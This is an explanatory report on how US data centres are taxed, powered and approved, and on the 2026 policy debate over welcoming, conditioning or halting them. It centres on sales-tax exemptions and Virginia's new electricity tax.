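# Data-centre construction: its effects on public revenue and the debate over permitting it

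## How data centres are taxed, powered and approved

A data centre is a building that houses computer servers and the power and cooling equipment that keeps them running. Cloud storage, card payments, video streaming and company software all depend on data centres, and demand for artificial intelligence (AI) has made them much larger and more numerous in the 2020s. They employ few people for their cost and use a great deal of electricity, and a single one can become the biggest taxpayer in its county. American counties, states and members of Congress are now arguing over whether to welcome data centres, admit them on conditions, or halt them. To follow most of that argument, readers need to know who taxes data centres, who supplies their power and who can reject them.

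### What a data centre is made of

*Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI* (Alvarez, Argente and colleagues, 2026) likens a data centre to a factory whose product is computation. Its inputs are land, a structure, power equipment, cooling, servers, a fibre-optic connection and a small specialised staff. Electricity arrives through a substation and powers the servers, which turn it into heat that the cooling system must remove. Diesel generators usually stand outside in case the grid fails. According to *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid* (Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt, 2026), a briefing from the research service of the US Congress, computing equipment takes roughly half of the electricity and cooling another 40%. New AI sites use a much smaller share for anything besides computing. In its model of a large one, the research institute Epoch AI assumes that everything else adds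 only 14% to the electricity the computing equipment uses.

The industry measures a data centre's size by its electricity demand in megawatts (MW); 1,000 MW make a gigawatt (GW). Wiseman (2026), of Penn State's Center for Energy Law and Policy, estimates that one megawatt of continuous supply can power 400 to 600 homes, while Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) puts the figure closer to 1,000. Most existing data centres are small, often 1 or 2 MW. Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid (2026), in *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers*, note that new requests to connect to the grid generally exceed 100 MW and can approach 1 GW. Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana, among the largest, covers about 3,650 acres and has a design capacity of up to 5 GW, about a fifth of what all the power plants in the state can generate at the summer peak.

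A hyperscale data centre is one that a cloud or AI company builds at very large scale for its own computing. There is no agreed minimum size. Lawson and colleagues use a floor of 5,000 servers and 10,000 square feet, while Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid reserve the word for buildings of at least a million square feet. Lawmakers tend to avoid the problem by setting a threshold in megawatts. In a colocation data centre, the owner leases space to other companies. For tax purposes, a hyperscale site usually has one taxpayer, whereas a colocation site has a landlord who owns the building and tenants who typically own the servers.

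Most of the money goes on those machines. The cost model in Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts a site with 1 GW of computing equipment at $38 billion, made up of $26 billion for servers and networking and $12 billion for the facility, the land and the utility works. The model is a rule of thumb, since it applies the same price per watt everywhere, but the $12 billion, or $12 million per MW, falls within the industry range of $8.9 million to $23.3 million per MW without chips given in CRE Daily's *Data Center Construction Costs Jump 21% Since 2024*. Even the construction money mostly buys equipment. ConstructConnect, a construction-data company, cites an index in which electrical systems make up 48–54% of construction cost, mechanical systems (chiefly cooling) 22–33%, and the core and shell of the building only 9–14%. Together, the two sources imply that the building itself accounts for perhaps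 3 or 4% of the investment. Most of what a tax assessor values is therefore machinery, which the owner replaces every three to five years, according to Wiseman.

### One project through the tax system

Suppose a company builds that 1 GW site at Epoch AI's prices. It meets three main taxes.

| Tax | What it falls on | When | Who receives it | Usual relief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales and use tax | Purchase of servers and other equipment | At purchase, and again at each replacement | The state; in many states also counties and cities | Exemption |
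| Property tax | Land and building; in many states also servers | Every year | County, city and school district | Abatement |
| Corporate income tax | The owner's profit | Every year | The federal government and most states | Expensing |

At a combined sales tax rate of 6%, chosen here for illustration, the buyer would owe about $1.56 billion on the $26 billion of servers and networking. In most states the buyer would owe nothing, because a sales tax exemption frees data-centre equipment from both the sales tax and the use tax that otherwise applies to goods bought in another state. Exemptions are so common that Epoch AI sets this tax at zero in its model of a typical site.

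The law firm Venable's *Data Center Tax Incentives Under Pressure as States Reassess Costs* sets out several of the conditions attached to these exemptions. Illinois requires at least $250 million of investment over five years and 20 permanent jobs. Its exemption covers certain local taxes as well as state ones, so a state decision also reduces local revenue. Virginia's exemption generally runs to 2035, with extensions to 2040 or 2050 for owners who invest and hire enough. In a colocation building there, the landlord and tenants can qualify together, though each tenant has to sign its own agreement. An exemption is worth more than it first appears, because the owner saves the tax again each time it replaces its servers. Washington State stopped exempting replacement servers in July 2026.

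Property tax, by contrast, is due every year, whether or not the owner buys anything. The assessor values the land and building, and local governments apply their rates. Many places also levy a business personal property tax, a yearly tax on the depreciated value of movable business equipment. A county that charged 2% and counted servers at 50% of their cost in the first year, then ten percentage points less each year after, would collect $260 million on $26 billion of equipment in the first year, $208 million in the second and $52 million in the fifth. New servers would start the schedule again. Some states, including Illinois, Ohio and Pennsylvania, do not tax ordinary business equipment in this way, so local governments there have to rely mostly on taxing the land and building.

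A county or city that wants a data centre may offer an abatement, a reduction of property tax for a set number of years. Sometimes a negotiated yearly payment replaces the tax. Outsiders find it hard to tell how much these deals are worth. Epoch AI tried to estimate the average abatement for large data centres and found many agreements incomplete or impossible to compare.

Tax on profit goes mainly to the federal government, which charges 21%. Most states also tax profit, but they commonly divide a national company's profit among themselves according to where its customers are, so the state that hosts the servers may be able to tax little of it. The relief from profit tax is expensing, which lets a company deduct the whole cost of equipment from taxable profit in the year of purchase instead of over the equipment's life. Congress made full expensing permanent for equipment such as servers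 in 2025. A company with enough profit to use the deduction lowers its federal bill by about $5.5 billion in the first year if it buys $26 billion of equipment, compared with $1.1 billion a year if it had to deduct the cost evenly over five years. The total deduction is the same either way, but the government collects its money later, and the cost of that delay depends on how long the company keeps buying equipment.

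Data Center Frontier's *Navigating Virginia's Data Center Boom* describes a new state tax of 1.1 cents on each kilowatt-hour that data centres in Virginia use, in force since July 2026. The tax is capped at $600 million a year for the whole state. On Epoch AI's assumptions about running time and cooling, the 1 GW site would use about 7 billion kilowatt-hours a year and owe about $78 million before any refund under the cap. The tax would add about 13% to the average industrial electricity price in Epoch AI's model. The legislature kept the sales tax exemption for data-centre machines in the same budget as the new tax.

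### The same project through approval

To build a data centre, a company needs site approval from local government, emissions and water permits from the state, and electricity from a utility.

The first step in approval is zoning, in which a county or city divides its land into districts and lists what owners may build in each. Where the list includes data centres, the project is by-right development, which means that planning staff check the drawings against the code and no elected official votes. Staff can reject a plan for breaking the rules, but not because neighbours object. Elsewhere, the company must apply for a rezoning, a special exception or a special use permit, which the elected board can refuse or grant with conditions on noise, height and distance from homes. Companies and neighbours therefore have reason to contest the by-right list itself. JD Supra's *Recent Legislative and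 Local Actions Affecting Data Center Development in Virginia* reports that Loudoun County, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres, considered a proposal to end by-right approval in the last three districts that allowed it.

Other safeguards can depend on whether a project is by-right. The Code of Virginia's *Siting of data centers; site assessment* requires a locality to obtain a site assessment before it approves a rezoning, special exception or special use permit for a facility of 100 MW or more. A by-right project needs none of those approvals so, as the provision is worded, it would not need the assessment either.

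Local governments get their power over land use from the state. Wiseman explains that "home rule" states generally give counties and cities wide authority, while "Dillon's Rule" states give them less, though many localities in those states still write detailed ordinances. A state can also take the decision away from them, as West Virginia has done for data centres it certifies as "high impact".

Environmental permits come next. State agencies issue most of them, applying federal air and water law under delegated authority, along with any stricter state law. Data centres fall under air-quality rules because of their generators. One site in Virginia has 245 of them, and a company that installs gas turbines for its main power supply needs an air permit for those as well. An agency can deny a permit if the project would exceed the limits, but more often it grants the permit with conditions. In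 July 2026, New York's governor paused state environmental permits for new hyperscale data centres for up to a year. A temporary halt on approving new projects is called a moratorium, and officials usually write new rules while it lasts. The federal government issues no general licence for data centres, but its agencies handle special cases, such as projects that involve federal land or a nuclear reactor.

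The last step is getting power, and at this stage projects are usually delayed rather than refused. Most data centres buy from the local utility, which has a monopoly in its territory and in return must serve everyone there. The grid has spare capacity on most days, so the utility studies whether the new demand would overload it on the hottest afternoons and coldest nights. If it would, Lawson and colleagues explain, the customer must wait for new power lines or plants. A data centre takes one to two years to build and transmission lines take longer, so a project that has its zoning and permits may still stand idle. Some developers plan to generate their own power on site. According to an industry count that Lawson and colleagues cite, a quarter of planned capacity depends on this, but only about 2% of the announced on-site generation was running by mid-2026.

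In much of the country, a regional grid operator also helps decide which large loads may join the transmission network. The largest, PJM, runs the grid and wholesale market in Washington, D.C., and all or part of 13 states from Illinois to Virginia. It also holds a capacity auction, in which it pays power plants in advance for promising to be available in a later year. When expected demand rises faster than supply, the auction price can rise, and utilities pass the cost on to ratepayers, the customers who pay regulated electricity bills. State utility commissions decide how to divide such costs. Their main tool for data centres is the large-load tariff, a set of special terms, such as minimum payments and long contracts, for very big customers.

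In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered the regional grid operators under its authority to show that their rules for connecting large loads are adequate or to propose better ones. Most of Texas is outside the commission's authority because the Texas grid trades very little power with other states. The Texas governor ordered a pause in August 2026 while officials audit the data centres waiting to connect.

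### How much companies are building

Four companies, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, control most of the world's hyperscale capacity, according to a document from the South Dakota Legislature. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts their combined capital spending at more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% above a year earlier, and their plans for the whole year at $720–740 billion. Amazon expects to spend about $220 billion and Microsoft about $170 billion, figures that also appear in Chittum (2026), *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*. These worldwide totals include spending on things other than data centres, such as Amazon's warehouses, and exclude all other builders. They therefore indicate only the order of magnitude of spending on American data-centre construction.

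Even the number of buildings is uncertain, since a "data centre" can be a closet with a few servers. One industry directory listed 4,767 in the United States in September 2026, including 674 in Virginia and 537 in Texas. The Pew Research Center, using the same directory in April, counted just over 3,000 in operation and more than 1,500 planned. Pew also found that 87% of existing data centres are in urban areas, while 67% of planned ones are in rural areas, where a single project has a much larger effect on the local budget.

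Estimates of how much electricity US data centres use agree fairly well. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) puts their 2024 use at 192 terawatt-hours (192 billion kilowatt-hours), or 4.7% of the national total. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) gives about 4.5% for the same year. In Virginia the share is above 20%. Data centres worldwide used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, roughly 1.5% of all electricity.

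The forecasts are much less precise. Smith and colleagues expect data centres to use 649 terawatt-hours in 2030, or 11.8% of American electricity, within a range of 9.5% to 15.3%; Watten and colleagues cite a projection of 9–17%. If the central estimate holds, data centres will account for a third of the growth in the country's electricity demand from 2024 to 2030. Sceptics say that developers announce far more than they build, and Goldman Sachs expects only 50–60% of the capacity due in the next year or two to open on time. This objection applies less to Smith and colleagues' forecast than to most, because they start from expected shipments of servers and chips rather than announced projects. But they do not model a shortage of grid power, so their forecast could be too high if some of those servers cannot be connected.

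Governments have responded to the data-centre boom in opposite ways. The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers* (2026) contrasts New York's moratorium with a decision in Box Elder County, Utah, where commissioners voted unanimously in spring 2026 to advance a 40,000-acre project despite local protests. A third position, between welcoming data centres and pausing or refusing them, is to admit them if they pay their full costs and meet conditions on power, water and noise. People who hold these positions often want similar things for a community but disagree about the facts. They dispute how much tax a host keeps, and for how long. They also dispute the but-for share, the share of subsidised investment that would not have come without the subsidy. The value of every exemption depends on this share. They disagree about what the boom adds to national revenue once companies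 have expensed their servers, how many lasting jobs it brings, and whether it raises or lowers other people's electricity bills. Finally, they disagree about whether a refusal prevents a data centre or merely causes displacement, in which the project moves to another place that will take both the building and the tax.

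## The case for welcoming data centres

Trade associations, free-market think tanks, campaigners for lower taxes and some politicians from both parties want the United States to build more data centres, and faster. They argue that a data centre pays its host community far more than it costs, that exempting its servers from sales tax is not a special favour, and that the country will fall behind China if its towns keep refusing data centres.

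### Much tax, few services

Local governments spend most of their money on services for people. A new housing estate brings more schoolchildren, traffic and police calls, whereas a data centre of the same value brings a small staff and expensive equipment. The county taxes the building and, in many states, the equipment, but spends little on services for the site. It can spend the surplus on schools or use it to lower the tax rate on homes.

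NetChoice's *Data Centers 101*, a briefing from an association of internet companies, cites DeKalb, Illinois, where a Meta data centre opened in 2023. According to the city's mayor, it brought the schools an extra $19 million a year with no jump in enrolment, and the combined local tax rate fell from 11.5% to 7.9%. In case another use of the land would have raised more revenue, New Albany, Ohio, requires each of the 40 data centres it has attracted since 2010 to pay at least as much every year as offices or advanced manufacturing would have generated on the same site. In Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, Microsoft's tax bill is about $20 million a year, the largest in Racine County, according to Badger Institute's *Sales tax exemption isn’t a subsidy but a common shield*. The most commonly cited example is Loudoun County, Virginia, which got 38% of its 2025 revenue from data centres, according to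 the National Taxpayers Union's *Data Centers*.

Advocates chose these places because they did well. The saving on services probably holds almost anywhere, but the tax varies widely with local law. Walczak's *State Taxation of Data Centers* modelled the same $1 billion data centre in 12 places. Once established, it would pay state and local governments $3.8 million a year in Charlotte, North Carolina, and $22.1 million in Santa Clara County, California.

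### Servers as a business input

*Sound Policies, Not Subsidies* (Walczak 2026), a paper for the National Taxpayers Union, gives the fullest defence of the sales tax exemption. It starts from the premise that a sales tax should fall on final consumption, meaning what households buy for themselves. A company uses a machine to make a product, which the state can tax when a household buys it. If the state also taxes the machine, the company adds that tax to the product's price, and the state then taxes the higher price. Economists call this tax pyramiding.

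Suppose a cloud company buys $100 of servers and uses them to sell computing to a retailer for $150. The retailer uses the computing to sell goods to a shopper for $250. The sales tax rate is 6%, and each company passes on all the tax it pays.

| | State taxes only the shopper's purchase | State also taxes the servers | State also taxes the servers and the computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on servers | $0 | $6.00 | $6.00 |
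| Tax on computing | $0 | $0 | $9.36 |
| Tax at the till | $15.00 | $15.36 | $15.92 |
| Total tax | $15.00 | $21.36 | $31.28 |
| Total tax as a share of $250 | 6.0% | 8.5% | 12.5% |

When the state taxes the servers, the retailer has to raise its price from $250 to $256, and the shopper pays 6% on that. The total tax rises by $6.36, though the receipt still shows a rate of 6%. Only 36 cents of the increase is tax on tax. The other $6 taxes the value of the servers a second time, because the $250 price already included it. Other countries' consumption taxes fall only on the value each company adds, so at the same rate they would collect $15 in total however many companies took part.

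Servers account for 40% of the final price in this example, far more than they would for most goods. If they accounted for $1 of the $250, taxing them would add about 6 cents. Walczak replies that the cost recurs along the supply chain. The farm, the cereal factory and the supermarket all pay for computing, so some sales tax would end up even in the price of groceries, which most states have chosen not to tax.

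A tax on servers probably affects where companies build more than a sales tax on their customers does, because customers pay their own state's tax whichever company they buy from. At the national average rate of 7.52%, Walczak's model data centre would owe $58.3 million in its first year and $9.7 million in each later year as it replaced equipment. The later payments would take 29% of its profit, assuming it earned $33 million a year, only 3.3% of the sum invested. The tax's share of profit would halve if the company earned twice as much. Even so, avoiding a $58 million bill is a good reason to choose a state that doesn't tax the equipment.

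Walczak argues that many people call this ordinary exemption a subsidy because of the way states wrote it. Most states already exempted factory machinery, but in language that did not fit a business whose product is data. In the late 2000s Virginia was losing projects to North Carolina and other states, and its legislature responded with an exemption that companies could get only by signing an agreement to invest and hire. Other states copied the arrangement. By Walczak's count, 41 of the 45 states with a sales tax now exempt manufacturing machinery automatically, but only New York and West Virginia do the same for all data centres. In Texas the manufacturers' exemption is worth $11.5 billion a year and meets no opposition, while the data-centre exemption, worth a little over $1 billion, is controversial.

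Comparing data centres with factories, however, favours the data centres, because states treat factories unusually well. *Total state and local business taxes* (2025), which Ernst & Young prepared with the Council On State Taxation, an association that represents business taxpayers, estimates that companies paid $245.3 billion in sales tax on their own purchases in fiscal 2024, or 41.8% of all state and local sales tax. The council's earlier study, *The impact of imposing sales taxes on business inputs*, gave almost the same share for 2017. Taxing business purchases is therefore a normal part of American sales taxes, however undesirable the resulting pyramiding. Some states limit their machinery exemption to manufacturers, so a shop or an insurance agency that buys computers there pays the tax. A data centre with an exemption is treated roughly like a factory and better than the shop. Matt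 Brass, a Georgia state senator who voted for his state's exemption in 2018, led an effort in 2026 to end it for future projects. In Bloomberg Government's *Data Center Backlash Forces States to Rethink Generous Tax Break*, Brass says that data centres are still welcome but should pay "just like everyone else".

Critics also object that lawmakers meant these exemptions as incentives. LeRoy and Tarczynska (2025), in *Cloudy With a Loss of Spending Control*, a study for the subsidy watchdog Good Jobs First, argue that data-centre companies are the end users of their equipment and would normally owe the tax. In their view, the exemptions meet the American public-accounting definition of a tax abatement because the state gives up revenue in return for a company's promise of investment or jobs. Minnesota's exemption fits this description. Justice and Shepherd (2025) report in *Tax Expenditure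 Evaluation* that the legislature created it in 2011 to support jobs, and that a company building a new data centre must invest at least $30 million within four years to qualify.

The thresholds are hard to reconcile with a neutral tax. A state that wanted only to keep business inputs out of its sales tax would have no reason to set a minimum. With one, a large company may pay nothing while a small one pays the full rate on identical servers. Florida now reserves its exemption for sites with at least 100 MW of computing equipment, and Texas excludes colocation. Walczak cites such rules as proof that data centres get worse treatment than factories, but they also show that existing laws poorly implement the principle Walczak defends.

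Defenders of the exemption accept much of this and conclude that states should exempt more businesses. Center of the American Experiment's *Cost of doing business* calls for lower sales taxes on all of Minnesota's companies. Americans for Tax Reform points out that if this exemption is a subsidy, so is every other exemption for production inputs. Walczak disputes the claim that data centres are end users, replying that households do not buy racks of servers. Some of what data centres produce, such as free search and social media, never leads to a taxable sale. Walczak guesses that this is about 15% of their output and thinks it wrong to tax all servers to reach it. Reason Foundation's *Data center taxation should be guided by sound policy, not short-term gains* concedes that lawmakers sold the exemptions as a way to outbid other states, and that the boom was big enough to make bidding unnecessary.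 It would still keep the equipment exemption, but would repeal any unjustified break that other businesses lack.

The defenders have the better case on economics, since few specialists in public finance favour taxing business purchases. They are less convincing on fairness, because until states exempt everyone's equipment, other companies and shoppers must make up the lost revenue or do without the services it would have paid for. Walczak cites a 2005 study by the economist Benjamin Russo, which found that states could raise their output by 0.4% if they cut the taxation of business inputs by a quarter and replaced the revenue by charging a higher rate on everything else.

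The dispute over whether a tax exemption is a "subsidy" also affects how a state should judge it. If the exemption is an incentive, the state wastes money on every company that would have come anyway, so the right test is the but-for share, meaning the share of companies that would not have come without the exemption. If it is ordinary tax treatment, companies should receive it even if they would have come anyway.

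### Computing capacity and national strength

Saxby Chambliss, a former Republican senator from Georgia, and Kent Conrad, a former Democratic senator from North Dakota, make the national case in Roll Call's *Trump-Xi summit underscores risk of outright data center bans* (2026). They believe that leadership in AI, which depends on data centres, will determine the balance of economic and military power for decades. Under its latest five-year plan, China is aiming for a $1.4 trillion AI industry. It also intends to have twice as much data-centre capacity by 2030, while more than 300 American communities have adopted moratoria or bans. The former senators argue that a ban does not stop anyone from building AI, so a community that adopts one gives up construction jobs and tax revenue for nothing and the United States becomes less competitive.

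The local and national arguments for welcoming data centres are in tension. If a company takes a refused project to the next county, the first county loses the tax revenue but the country loses only some time. Supporters often predict that projects will move in this way. NetChoice says a moratorium would benefit other communities and states, and Walczak writes that the investments are coming and the only question is where. Refusals would weaken the country only if they became so common that companies ran short of sites or lost years looking for them. Chambliss and Conrad think this is a real danger, and they can point to the pauses in New York and Texas as well as the local bans.

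The Chinese figures do not by themselves show that the United States is falling behind. The $1.4 trillion is a target for the whole AI industry, not a budget for data centres. Doubling China's capacity by 2030 would not obviously outpace American growth either, since Smith and colleagues' central forecast is that US data centres will use 3.4 times as much electricity in 2030 as in 2024. But that forecast would be too high if so many permits were refused that companies had nowhere to install their servers.

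### Zoning, permits and stable exemptions

Developers like by-right zoning because they know in advance where they can build without winning a vote. The Northern Virginia Technology Council's *The Impact of Data Centers on Virginia's State and Local Economies* (2026) partly credits faster local review and the 2010 tax exemption for making Northern Virginia the world's largest data-centre hub. It also credits the region's early internet history, fibre network and reliable power, so it is hard to tell how much zoning and permitting contributed.

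A company can lose money it has already invested when the rules change. According to WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*, the developer ECO TIP West says it spent more than $11 million on a planned 750 MW data centre in North Carolina after a Chatham County zoning permit confirmed that the use was allowed by right. The company is now suing to overturn the county's moratorium.

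Supporters of faster permits say they are not asking for weaker standards. A commentator in the Washington Examiner notes that data centres already fall under state rules and federal laws such as the Clean Air Act and the Endangered Species Act. The National Taxpayers Union blames delays on overlapping reviews, unclear timelines and excessive litigation. It reports that in some areas a new power source takes eight years to come online, up from less than two in 2008. Chambliss and Conrad want agencies to fast-track both data-centre permits and grid upgrades. They also want Congress to pass a single national framework for AI, in place of 50 conflicting sets of state rules, and they want governments to support domestic production of turbines and transformers.

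Companies also want stable exemptions, because they replace their servers often and need to know whether the next ones will be exempt. Walczak criticises Washington State for ending its exemption for replacement servers after companies had invested on the understanding that it would last until at least 2048. Walczak would prefer exemptions to be automatic, as they are for factories, but says states should at least honour the agreements they have signed.

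Not all supporters of tax relief also support property tax abatements. The National Taxpayers Union is wary of deals that favour one industry, and notes that Microsoft has declined all property tax abatements in St. Joseph County, Indiana. NetChoice would keep abatements but design them to reward additional investment without giving away more than necessary.

The sharpest disagreement is over what should happen when a community refuses a data centre. The Regulatory Review reports that several states have passed laws limiting what municipalities can do. According to the law firm Bracewell (2026), experts think the federal government could go further and try to override local bans, and they see precedents in earlier fights over gas pipelines and long-distance power lines. Scott Segal of Bracewell considers data centres "too important" for the country not to build. The Ohio Mayors Alliance,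 in *Data Centers, Local Control, and What’s Next at the Statehouse*, also welcomes the investment but wants each local government to decide, because the effects differ from place to place.

If a data centre is a good bargain for its neighbours, most communities should accept one voluntarily, so those who favour overriding local decisions have to explain why that is necessary. One possible reason is that residents notice noise and new power lines more readily than a lower tax rate. Another is that no county has much reason to weigh the national interest. By-right zoning avoids some of this conflict because the county still chooses where data centres may go, though it can no longer reject a particular project that meets its zoning code.

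## The case for building only if data centres pay their way

Many politicians and campaigners would let companies build data centres only if the owners cover the costs they cause and give the host a fair share of the gains. Good Jobs First, a watchdog that wants to end the industry's tax breaks, is one of the best-known groups in this camp. Governor Abigail Spanberger of Virginia, a Democrat, has often said that data centres should "pay their fair share", according to Inside Climate News' *Virginia Senate Proposes to End Data Center Tax Exemption in January*. Among Republican governors, Mike DeWine of Ohio has suspended new sales tax exemptions and Greg Abbott of Texas has proposed ending his state's exemption, according to The Commonwealth Institute, a Virginia think tank. In Congress, limits on giant data centres have strong support in both parties, which is rare, according to News From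 The States' *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck* (2026).

Asking a data centre to cover its costs is different from asking it to pay a fair share. It covers its costs if nobody else has to pay for the substation, power line or road it needs, and engineers can estimate those sums. A fair share is an additional payment that no formula sets, and its size depends on the host community's bargaining position. A data centre could pay for every power line it uses and still owe no tax on its servers, or pay heavy property tax while its neighbours' electricity bills rise.

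### Whether hosts can ask for more

For most of the industry's history, counties competed for data centres. In their Brookings Institution study *Turning the data center boom into long-term, local prosperity*, Goetzel, Muro and Methkupally (2026) argue that counties are gaining bargaining power because companies now compete for the few very large sites that can get power and approval soon. A company that needs a site quickly would rather make concessions than wait.

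If a company values a site in one county at $500 million more than its next-best site, because it could get power there two years sooner, the county can ask for up to $500 million in taxes or other benefits before the company does better by going elsewhere. But if a neighbouring county has an equally good site, it can offer to accept $400 million, and the first county can respond with $300 million, until the payment barely makes up for the noise, the traffic and the loss of the land. If three companies want the two sites, they have to bid against each other, and the price goes back up. The host's leverage therefore depends much more on how many good sites there are for each company that wants one than on the company's wealth.

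Sites seem to have become scarcer as companies' spending has surged and local bans have spread. Each refusal improves the bargaining position of the places that still allow data centres.

Goetzel and colleagues nevertheless say communities have only "a sliver" of leverage. Developers often choose sites in secret, which sets states and localities against each other, and officials who fear missing out tend to take the first offer or negotiate only its details. An official who does not know which other counties are competing, if any, cannot tell how much to ask for. A state can stop its counties from undercutting one another by setting minimum terms for all of them, but other states can still undercut those terms. The study's optimism about partnerships deserves some caution because Brookings's donors include Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Goetzel has advised an emerging data-centre company.

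A host's leverage also grows once a data centre is built, because the company can no longer walk away and can only send its next servers somewhere else. Companies want long contracts to stop the host from raising its price later, and these can lock in bad terms as well as good ones. In Ohio, existing agreements on the sales tax exemption run for years and sometimes decades. State senator Brian Chavez says in WYSU's *Tax break debate stalls new Ohio data center laws. What now?* (2026) that legislators cannot undo them because "that cake is baked and half eaten". SWVA Today's *Va. budget leaders look for $1.6 billion from data centers* reports that Amazon bought more than 800 acres in King George County, Virginia, for $169 million. It sued after a newly elected board voted to reconsider its deal with the county. A host therefore has most to gain by settling its demands before it approves anything.

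### What a host can demand

The most direct demand is that data centres pay ordinary taxes. Good Jobs First asks states not to exempt them from sales, use and utility taxes or give them income tax credits for investing or hiring. The AI Now Institute's *Repeal or Limit Corporate Tax Exemptions* endorses these demands and also opposes local property tax abatements. It commends Minnesota for repealing its sales tax exemption for data centres' electricity. In June 2026 the Pennsylvania House voted with bipartisan support to revoke the state's tax exemption for data-centre equipment. According to the Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *State House votes to revoke tax break for data center industry* (2026), one representative's home county had proposals for 16 data centres.

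Ohio's governor could suspend only new sales-tax exemptions for data centres, so companies that already had one kept it. Stein (2026), in *Legislature could rein in data centers' sales-tax break by taxing their equipment*, wants the legislature to tax the equipment instead. Ohio does not now levy such a tax, but one could apply to companies whose exemptions the state has promised to honour.

Refusing an abatement is simpler still, because the county only has to leave its normal tax in place. Some companies accept this, as Microsoft did in St. Joseph County, Indiana. The danger is that a rival county will offer an abatement.

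A community benefit agreement is a contract in which a developer promises a community money, training or other services, usually while it is seeking approval. Goetzel and colleagues find that officials often add these agreements at the end of a negotiation to calm opposition, and that the benefits are limited. They would rather communities offered faster permits in exchange for things that strengthen local industry, such as computing time for universities or joint research. Their main example is southeastern Wisconsin, where Microsoft has helped open a laboratory that advises manufacturers on AI, and is working with a technical college to train more than 1,000 people for data-centre jobs over five years. But these projects did not come from one negotiated bargain, so they are weak evidence of what a community could get from a reluctant company.

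Two of their other examples are less encouraging. Pennsylvania announced data-centre and grid deals worth $90 billion, but the concession that Goetzel and colleagues describe is $2 million from the AI company Anthropic for energy research and cybersecurity lessons in schools. That is about $1 for every $45,000 of announced investment. New Jersey offered AI companies up to $250 million in tax incentives if they invested similar sums in the state's technology sector, so the public would pay for much of that benefit.

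Financial guarantees can protect a utility's other customers if a project fails. If a utility builds a power line for a data centre that never opens, those customers may have to pay for it. ComEd, a utility in Illinois, is working with the state on a scheme that would give faster approval to projects the state considers especially valuable to the economy. Participating companies would have to make larger deposits and post collateral in case the expected demand and revenue do not appear. A deposit is more reliable than a promise because the utility already holds the money if the project fails. Large-load tariffs can provide similar protection.

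Hosts can also arrange for residents to receive money directly. Goetzel and colleagues point out that residents rarely see how much tax a data centre pays or where the money goes. They propose a "community equity endowment", a fund to which developers and investors would commit some of their shares in a project. If the project made a windfall, the fund would pay part of it to residents, who could take it as cash or computing time. The idea resembles Alaska's payments from oil revenue, except that people living beside a data centre that only broke even would receive nothing.

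### Virginia's 2026 settlement

Virginia has tested the bargaining argument on the largest scale. Aton (2026) explains in *Virginia Dems clinch deal to tax data centers* that the industry had long protected its tax breaks there by threatening to move. In 2026, with other states considering their own restrictions, Democrats in the state Senate bet that the threat had lost its force.

In February the Senate proposed ending the sales tax exemption and using the money for rebates to Virginians (VPM News, 2026). The House of Delegates, which Democrats also control, wanted to keep the exemption but attach environmental conditions. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), data centres would have to remove any carbon-emitting power plants from their sites, apart from backup generators, by July 2027, install cleaner backup generators by July 2031, and meet clean-energy targets ten years before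 the utility Dominion Energy has to. The Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade group, said that taxing the industry would "effectively halt investment" (Fortune, 2026). Spanberger opposed repeal, saying it would break the state's commitments to companies that had already invested.

Legislators adjourned in March without passing a budget. In June the House dropped its conditions and proposed a study instead. The Senate responded by proposing a yearly fee of $35 to $45 per kilowatt on diesel generators, which would have raised $582 million in the first fiscal year and $1.2 billion in the second, according to Bloomberg Law's *Virginia Senate Floats Data Center Fee to End Budget Impasse*. With the state facing its first government shutdown, the two chambers agreed on 19 June to keep the exemption and tax data centres' electricity. They passed the budget three days later, and Spanberger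 signed it on 30 June.

The compromise avoided the question of whether repeal would break a promise, because a tax on electricity did not change the companies' agreements with the state. Stuart, a state senator who negotiated on the budget, argued that those agreements acknowledge that the legislature may change its policy.

Virginia General Assembly's *Data center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026) sets these terms:

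| Term | Rule |
|---|---|
| Rate | 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour |
| Base | All electricity a data centre uses, whether it buys the power or generates its own |
| Threshold | Sites with equipment to handle at least 1 MW of power and cooling |
| Excluded | Facilities that mainly provide internet access or communications services |
| Who pays | The holder of the utility account, or whoever is responsible for the site's own generation |
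| Duration | 1 July 2026 to 30 June 2028 |
| Cap | $600 million a year for the general fund; the state refunds the rest, less its administrative costs, in proportion to what each operator paid |

The General Assembly expects the tax to raise $600 million a year, which equals the cap. Raising that much would require taxing about 54.5 billion kilowatt-hours a year, equal to a constant load of 6,200 MW. The state's data centres used roughly 5,050 MW in 2024, according to an estimate in News From The States based on forecasts of peak demand. If they used that much power all year, they would owe about $487 million. The official forecast is therefore plausible if their consumption has grown by about a quarter since then.

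Once the tax reaches the cap, further growth brings the state no more money, so new sites would mainly reduce what existing ones pay. If data centres used 109 billion kilowatt-hours, they would pay $1.2 billion and get about half of it back, which would lower the effective rate to 0.55 cents per kilowatt-hour.

The Piedmont Environmental Council, a Virginia conservation group, says in *Virginians' Electric Bills Are on the Line* that the tax recovers less than a third of what the exemption costs the state. It calls the tax and the accompanying studies "token gestures". Aton's figure of nearly $2 billion a year for the exemption supports that fraction. Divided among Virginia's roughly 8.8 million residents, $600 million would be about $68 each.

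Bacon's Rebellion's *Assembly To Data Centers*, a commentary hostile to the tax, objects that all the money goes to general spending and none to power plants, transmission lines or water systems. This criticism is sound if the tax is meant to make data centres cover their costs, but not if it is meant to give Virginians a share of the gains. FOX 5 DC's *Virginia orders data centers to pay for new transmission infrastructure* reports that the state's utility regulator, at the urging of Spanberger's administration, separately ordered data centres and other large customers to pay for certain new transmission projects that their developments require.

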